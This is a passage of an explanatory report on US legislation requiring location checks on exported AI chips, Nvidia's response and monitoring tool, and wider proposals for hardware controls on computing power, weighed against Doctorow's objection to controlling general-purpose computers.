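| Methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | Audits, certifications, timing checks or others that Commerce accepts | About four options, including audits and timing checks, with Commerce choosing |

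The August draft, like the original bill, defined covered chips by their export classifications, which include data-centre chips and a few of the most powerful gaming cards. But the draft added that Commerce need not require checks on products "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", and it let the department exclude them from the definition. It also exempted factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The duty would therefore fall mainly on the few firms that design AI accelerators, which are a convenient point of control.

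The requirement would partly cover chips already abroad. It would apply when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it could affect an older chip at its next sale but not while the chip stays with its present owner.

The August draft allowed two methods of compliance that put nothing in the chip, which made it much weaker as a device mandate. A company could comply through periodic inspections at the customer's site, and an American cloud company could instead certify that it still had all its chips under secure control. The March text kept inspections as an option, so Commerce would decide whether the law requires a built-in feature at all.

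Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the committee text requires only "periodic" inspections, as the August draft did. A data centre that knew when the inspectors were coming could borrow chips to replace missing ones or remove evidence, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits, since periodic visits can be unannounced. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that chip companies lobbied for them, but offers no direct evidence of lobbying.

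The August draft would also have given Commerce two years to study stronger mechanisms, including their cost, their effect on performance and how easily someone could defeat them. If Commerce found any worth adding, it would have had two more years to require them. The draft was clearly unfinished, since it made the report on this study due a year before the study itself and still contained a drafter's question about what records exporters had to keep.

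### Location checks and kill switches

A location check reports where a chip is but, unlike a kill switch, does not disable it. The two are easy to confuse because someone who can locate a smuggled chip will naturally want to turn it off.

A disabling function could work in several ways. The manufacturer or a government might send a command remotely, as the owner of a stolen phone can. A chip might also disable itself when it detects that it has left an approved area (geofencing), or require a current licence to start, as in Foster's first plan. With licensing, nobody would have to send a command, but the issuer could still stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

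The 2025 bill did not require kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It ordered a study of possible later measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how an illegally acquired chip worked. Huizenga's August draft removed both, but still let Commerce study any other method the department thought appropriate.

The August draft also stated that it did not require Commerce to demand a kill switch, geofencing or a location mechanism in the hardware. Like the drunk-driving law, it did not prohibit these features either, so Commerce might still have been able to impose a disabling function later if it decided one was feasible. A company worried about that would want Congress to prohibit it.

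Their worry is reasonable. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to prove they had one before connecting. That would be a real kill switch, and it would be easier to introduce if chips could already identify themselves to a server.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

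On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that any existed.

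China also had commercial reasons to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the regulator could cite the Chip Security Act to support its doubts, even while the act was only a bill.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded the next week in a public statement. According to Export Compliance Daily, he argued that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too. He cited Clipper as the lesson from history. He also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can find and erase after a theft, arguing that the owner controls those functions and can choose not to use them.

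This is a good argument against a kill switch. An attacker who took control of one could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's data centre, and foreign governments would have to trust Washington never to use it. The argument is less convincing against a location check. Clipper's escrowed keys let officials decrypt private conversations, whereas a signed reply to a server contains no customer data and gives the server no control over the chip. The software that sends the reply could still have flaws, and a list of where every advanced chip is would interest spies. But these risks are much smaller, and Nvidia's statement did not clearly separate them from the larger ones.

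The comparison with Clipper is stronger on commercial grounds. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia may not like American tracking even if it is harmless, and a Chinese supplier could advertise chips without it. To address this risk, Huizenga's draft directed Commerce to assess foreign competitors and let it waive the requirements if too many foreign chips undermined them. For now, customers who want the best chips have few alternatives to Nvidia. The Chinese market also matters less than it did. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal.

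### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view. MIT Technology Review published it on 12 November 2026, in a report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm the conversation.

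Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so his word alone would not prove much, but other evidence supports his claim. Engineers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, as Dorsey's article notes, and Nvidia now markets software that does part of the job to its customers. Inspections would also satisfy the bill, and Nvidia already carries them out at customers' sites after delivery.

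"Untested" therefore seems more accurate than "infeasible". A demonstration in which the chip's operator cooperates shows that the measurement works, but not how well the system would perform across hundreds of thousands of chips when some owners were trying to falsify their chips' locations. The trade group would have had a stronger position if it had argued for a trial before a mandate instead of doubting the technology.

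### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The tool is free, and the company's blog described it as "opt-in". Customers install it to watch the health and performance of their chips, check cryptographically that the chips are genuine, and see where they are. The software estimates location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

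On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which models it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia supports the signed reports on only its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

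No law required Nvidia to do this, and no agreement with the government is publicly known, but the company was under heavy political pressure. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) recounts that Nvidia announced the move three days before Huang's Senate testimony, and after news reports of his relationship with an executive whose former employer is under investigation for smuggling chips to China. Carmakers had similarly promised automatic braking before NHTSA required it.

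The requirement weakens Reber's distinction between owner-controlled software and imposed controls, since a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips may no longer be able to decline the software. Buyers don't seem to mind much. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin the company would gladly promise to use the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He was more concerned about the delays the new export rules would cause honest buyers.

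Fleet Intelligence will mostly help honest companies prove that they follow the rules. A smuggler has no reason to install it, and a stolen chip would not appear in its records. A missing record helps only if someone knows which company should have the chip and looks for it. A law could require exporters to report missing chips, as the August draft would have done. Nvidia did not promise in its announcement to report them.

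### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other bills to it. By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

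By October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the plan needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, also supports all three bills. She said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", a simpler and broader requirement than the one in the Chip Security Act.

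As of 5 December, Congress had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the measures could still change or be dropped. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. This time Nvidia says it is working with Congress. In its November announcement, it expressed confidence in Congress to set export limits but did not endorse the Chip Security Act by name.

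If Congress keeps the March deadline and the president signs the bill this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Like the law on drunk-driving sensors, the Act would bind the agency first, and chip companies would have no obligations until Commerce chose a method.

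## Proposals to extend compute controls to all devices

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. Researchers have designed controls that would count an AI accelerator's calculations, stop it when a licence expired, limit how many chips could work together, or prove what the chips had computed. None of the main designs covers phones or laptops. The argument for extending compute controls to every device depends mostly on a prediction that ordinary computers will one day do what now takes a data centre.

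### Meters, licences and proofs

Two reports from early 2024 contain most of the basic ideas. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. The next month, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a broader case for regulating AI through its hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Large training runs can be found because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can withhold chips, and anyone can count the operations (individual multiplications and additions) a chip performs.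 Data and algorithms are much harder to find, withhold or count.

Usage reporting would need a reliable meter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari thinks they might be good enough to regulate cooperative cloud companies, but they would be weak against a company trying to hide a training run.

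*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further by proposing licences that expire. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The licensing authority renews the allowance by signing a random number that the block generates. The number changes each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts down the part of the chip it controls, so the authority could disable the chip remotely by refusing to sign. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100. In a milder version, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

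Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so another proposal would restrict the connections between chips. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a fixed set of authorised chips, but perhaps at less than a gigabyte a second with any others. Newer training methods are making this less useful. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes.

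Proof of training would let an inspector check a developer's account of what its chips did. The developer would save copies of the model's parameters during training and record the data used between copies, and the chips would log a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The inspector could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first and check whether the result matched the second. Repeating a few of these segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the inspector would need a computer that both sides trusted.

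*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a design called flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that each accelerator would sit in a sealed box with a second processor that monitored every instruction and data transfer. That processor could enforce a limit, or certify, without revealing a model, that training it had taken fewer than a given number of operations. If someone broke into the box, it would erase its keys and perhaps permanently disable the chip. A licence could require signatures from most of a group of governments, so that no single country could switch off another's chips.

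Most of these controls are not ready. Ansari says trustworthy meters, off-switches and proof of training still need research, and considers built-in limits on linking speculative. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Campaigners had drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) before either report appeared. A later draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with computing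 power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a monitored site, though they could still use it remotely. No government has adopted the draft.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare its thresholds with those in other plans, including *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the thresholds convert roughly as follows:

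| Plan | Monitoring or licensing begins at | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No separate limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

All three proposals would leave ordinary households alone. Scher and colleagues chose their threshold of 16 H100s partly for that reason, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own them. They also expected enforcement to become very difficult below about 100 chips. CNAS wanted controls mainly on the data-centre chips that export rules already covered. It would add limited controls to consumer graphics cards only if those became export-controlled too, and preferred that manufacturers make the two kinds of chip more distinct. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer chips for later research, noting that older and general-purpose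 chips lack the built-in security that monitoring needs.

The exemption may not last, because no clear technical line separates AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues therefore measure a cluster's total computing power, so a warehouse full of gaming cards would count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring flexHEG on every chip above some level of performance and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards would need an exemption. If that level stayed fixed while consumer chips improved, ordinary graphics cards would eventually exceed it without anyone having decided to regulate them.

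### The efficiency argument

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by combining 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and relating it to the number of training operations, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra operations raise capability, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the operations needed for a given score fall by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers' central figures were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a factor of about six.

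Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table shows how sixfold yearly gains would reduce that number, and how long the training would take on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. It uses their estimate that 16 H100s perform 10^22 training operations in 7.3 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years |
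| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After five years a single H100 could do the work in about five months. A fixed limit on private computing power would therefore protect less each year. To give the same protection after two years, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than half of one.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from only three families of models. One family implied fourfold gains and another twentyfold, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. Three years from now, the training would take 200 years on 16 H100s at the bottom of that range and 14 hours at the top. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, while the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate far higher than either.

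The example also assumes that gains are equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test, and that the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls as fast as the compute needed to reach a given average test score. It assumes that whoever owns the 16 chips knows the latest methods, many of which companies keep secret. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model, which can be large for systems that reason at length before they answer. But it also ignores improvements in chips, which would shorten the times.

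But people can use a model without training one. Many developers release open models, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall a copy. According to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several tests. Tests can overstate small models' abilities, and AI can improve a lot in a year. Still, this is better evidence for the argument than the training example, because it describes what home computers could already do.

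Inspectors would have trouble finding small groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, because these need conspicuous cooling equipment. A group of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary from outside. If a few chips in a spare room became dangerous, a government could not spot them from outside, and a control inside each device might be the only hardware control left.

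Almost nobody who makes the efficiency argument recommends extending compute controls to all devices. Scher and colleagues accept that the trend they describe would "eventually" make consumer computers dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable". They recommend restricting AI research instead, to stop the trend.

### Two very different targets

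Extending controls from accelerators to all devices would change the size of the job enormously. The figures for ordinary devices below are rough orders of magnitude:

| | AI accelerators | Phones, computers and other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | One firm, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three make the high-speed memory | Hundreds of brands |
| Yearly sales | Millions | More than a billion |
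| Installed base | About 20 million leading chips | Several billion |
| Typical lifetime | Around five years | Three to six years for phones and laptops, longer for cars and industrial machines |
| Owners | Mostly large companies | Most of the world's adults |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to the companies that owned them. The stock is growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

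Manufacturers are a smaller obstacle than they appear in the table. A few firms design most phone and laptop processors, and many of them rely on TSMC to make the chips, so governments could probably reach most new devices by regulating these companies. Devices already in use would be much harder to control. Manufacturers could add some checks through firmware updates, but owners could refuse the updates, and older chips may have nowhere secure to store a cryptographic key.

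Even for accelerators, the delay could make a mandate ineffective. CNAS's development time plus Ansari's four years for replacement comes to between five and a half and eight years. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a given capability would need about 19,000 times fewer operations after five and a half years. A projection that far ahead is unreliable, but a mandate that started only after home computers became dangerous would clearly come too late.

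Enforcement also depends on who owns the devices. CNAS suggests making accelerators tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks, and inspecting them occasionally. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres big enough to hold 100 H100s, which would be difficult but possible to inspect. No agency could inspect billions of homes. A control in a laptop would have to resist tampering by its owner without inspections, and anyone who found a software flaw could publish a method for others to use.

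### Telling forbidden AI from ordinary arithmetic

A copier can recognise a banknote because a central bank prints the same pattern on every note. AI programs carry no such mark, and they mostly multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results, much as games, climate simulations and financial models do.

Software can often recognise AI training by its side effects, such as steady power use and heavy network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But that result came from data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a developer splits training among several providers.

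A control that could recognise AI computation would still have to pick out the illegal uses, because nearly all AI computation is lawful. The treaty drafts make a training run illegal based on its total size, which a single device may be unable to measure. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Detecting this would require comparing the records of all 58 jobs. On ordinary computers, every device would have to report its work to a central authority.

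A regulator could avoid this by setting the limit so low that even small jobs needed permission. But Puri, a researcher Ansari cites, warns that limits low enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Better software cannot remove the problem entirely either. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly what it will do. Detectors could still be right most of the time, but their opponents would look for the exceptions.

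### Doctorow's objection

The best-known argument against such controls is older than modern AI. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Doctorow (2011) argued that legislators treat computers like cars when they are more like wheels. Legislators can ban hands-free phones in cars, and the cars still work. They wouldn't try to stop bank robbers by redesigning the wheel, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Similarly, any computer that can run every other program can also run a spreadsheet, so a manufacturer can't leave spreadsheets out as it could a car phone.

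A manufacturer ordered to block one kind of program has to ship a complete computer and add software that watches the owner and intervenes. Doctorow called the result "a computer with spyware". Since the owner would remove this software if possible, it has to hide or resist removal. The law then has to forbid people from studying it or telling others how to defeat it. His example was Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop copying. The software made customers' computers misreport which programs were running.

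The Hollings bill of 2002 would have required copy protection in nearly every digital device. Doctorow later expected demands for such controls to spread beyond copyright, with every industry and government that had a grievance asking for bans on programs it disliked. He thought that repressive governments would use the same locks to require surveillance. He conceded that some future programs "will even freak me out", but argued that banning them this way would fail and leave the surveillance in place.

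CNAS points out that iPhones already refuse unauthorised apps. Hundreds of millions of people accept this, so owners can tolerate a device that refuses some software. But iPhones do this by blocking everything Apple has not approved. A government that wanted the same protection on every computer would have to approve all software, including programs people write for themselves, which is much more than blocking one kind of program.

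A more promising reply is that a meter or a slow connection can limit how much a chip computes without inspecting what it computes. This works well for accelerators, because few people need the power of 10,000 H100s for anything but AI. It works badly for home computers, where the dangerous amount of computing might be no more than a keen gamer uses in a month. The regulator would then have to find out what the computing was for, and Doctorow's objection would apply in full.

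FlexHEG's supporters would answer that cryptography can reduce the spying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that such hardware could show that a model stayed below a limit without revealing technical details. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a company that wants to prove it obeys a treaty. But a household would gain nothing from the proof, and would still own a processor that monitored everything the computer did and that nobody in the house could turn off.

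*Not a war on computing* argued that Doctorow was too pessimistic. It was a reply from EFF-Austin, a Texas digital-rights group he once helped to direct, and it predicted that heavy computing would move from personal machines to the cloud. This has largely happened for AI, which is a good reason to regulate data centres first. But regulating data centres would not help with models small enough to run at home.

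### Concentrated power

Whoever signed the licences for every computer could stop a newspaper, a political party or a foreign hospital from working. Sastry and colleagues support governing computing power, but Ansari reports their warning that such governance could leak private and commercial information, concentrate power and let corrupt officials misuse tools such as chip registries. Large AI companies might also shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Most countries make no advanced chips, so they would depend on the few that do for permission to use their own computers.

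Requiring several governments to sign would protect against one of them acting alone. It would protect a country's own citizens much less, because governments might agree to ignore each other's abuses. It could also cause chips to stop working if the signatories fell out or someone attacked their systems.

Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing could concentrate power even more. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who accepts that prediction has good reason to tolerate inspectors in data centres, but less reason to accept controls on every device, because governments could adopt narrower controls instead.

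### Controlling something else

The obvious alternative to controlling all devices is to control data centres. Cloud companies already record what hardware customers use and can suspend their accounts, and Ansari rates both measures as ready to use now. They would reach most large training runs without requiring controls on personal devices. If the efficiency argument is right, these measures will fail, though perhaps not for years. A determined state could also still hide a data centre.

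Governments could instead restrict the release of dangerous models. This would regulate a few developers and directly address the problem that home computers can run models others have trained. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting distribution is counterproductive and that checks should be built into hardware instead. But checks in data-centre hardware cannot stop someone from running a released model at home, so someone would still have to decide which models to release.

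The research limits that Scher and colleagues favour would affect even fewer people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance leading AI, compared with billions of device owners. But governments would have to interview researchers and punish some kinds of publication, which would seriously restrict science. The limits would also become less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, a danger that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

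### Would a grave danger change the politics?

Supporters of strict controls often concede that no government would adopt them today. Scher and colleagues expect this to change if leaders come to believe AI could kill everyone, and say even a 10 per cent chance should be enough. They propose starting with cheaper steps and adding stricter ones as political support grows.

The prediction is plausible, because people accept restrictions in emergencies that they would otherwise refuse. But while a government can close a data centre in a day, built-in controls take years to design and spread, so legislators would have to act on a forecast, before the public had seen the danger. For accelerators, CNAS proposes that the government require the security features in advance and leave them unused until it needs them. If the same plan covered every phone and laptop, people would have to buy devices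 with a dormant kill switch and trust all future governments with it.
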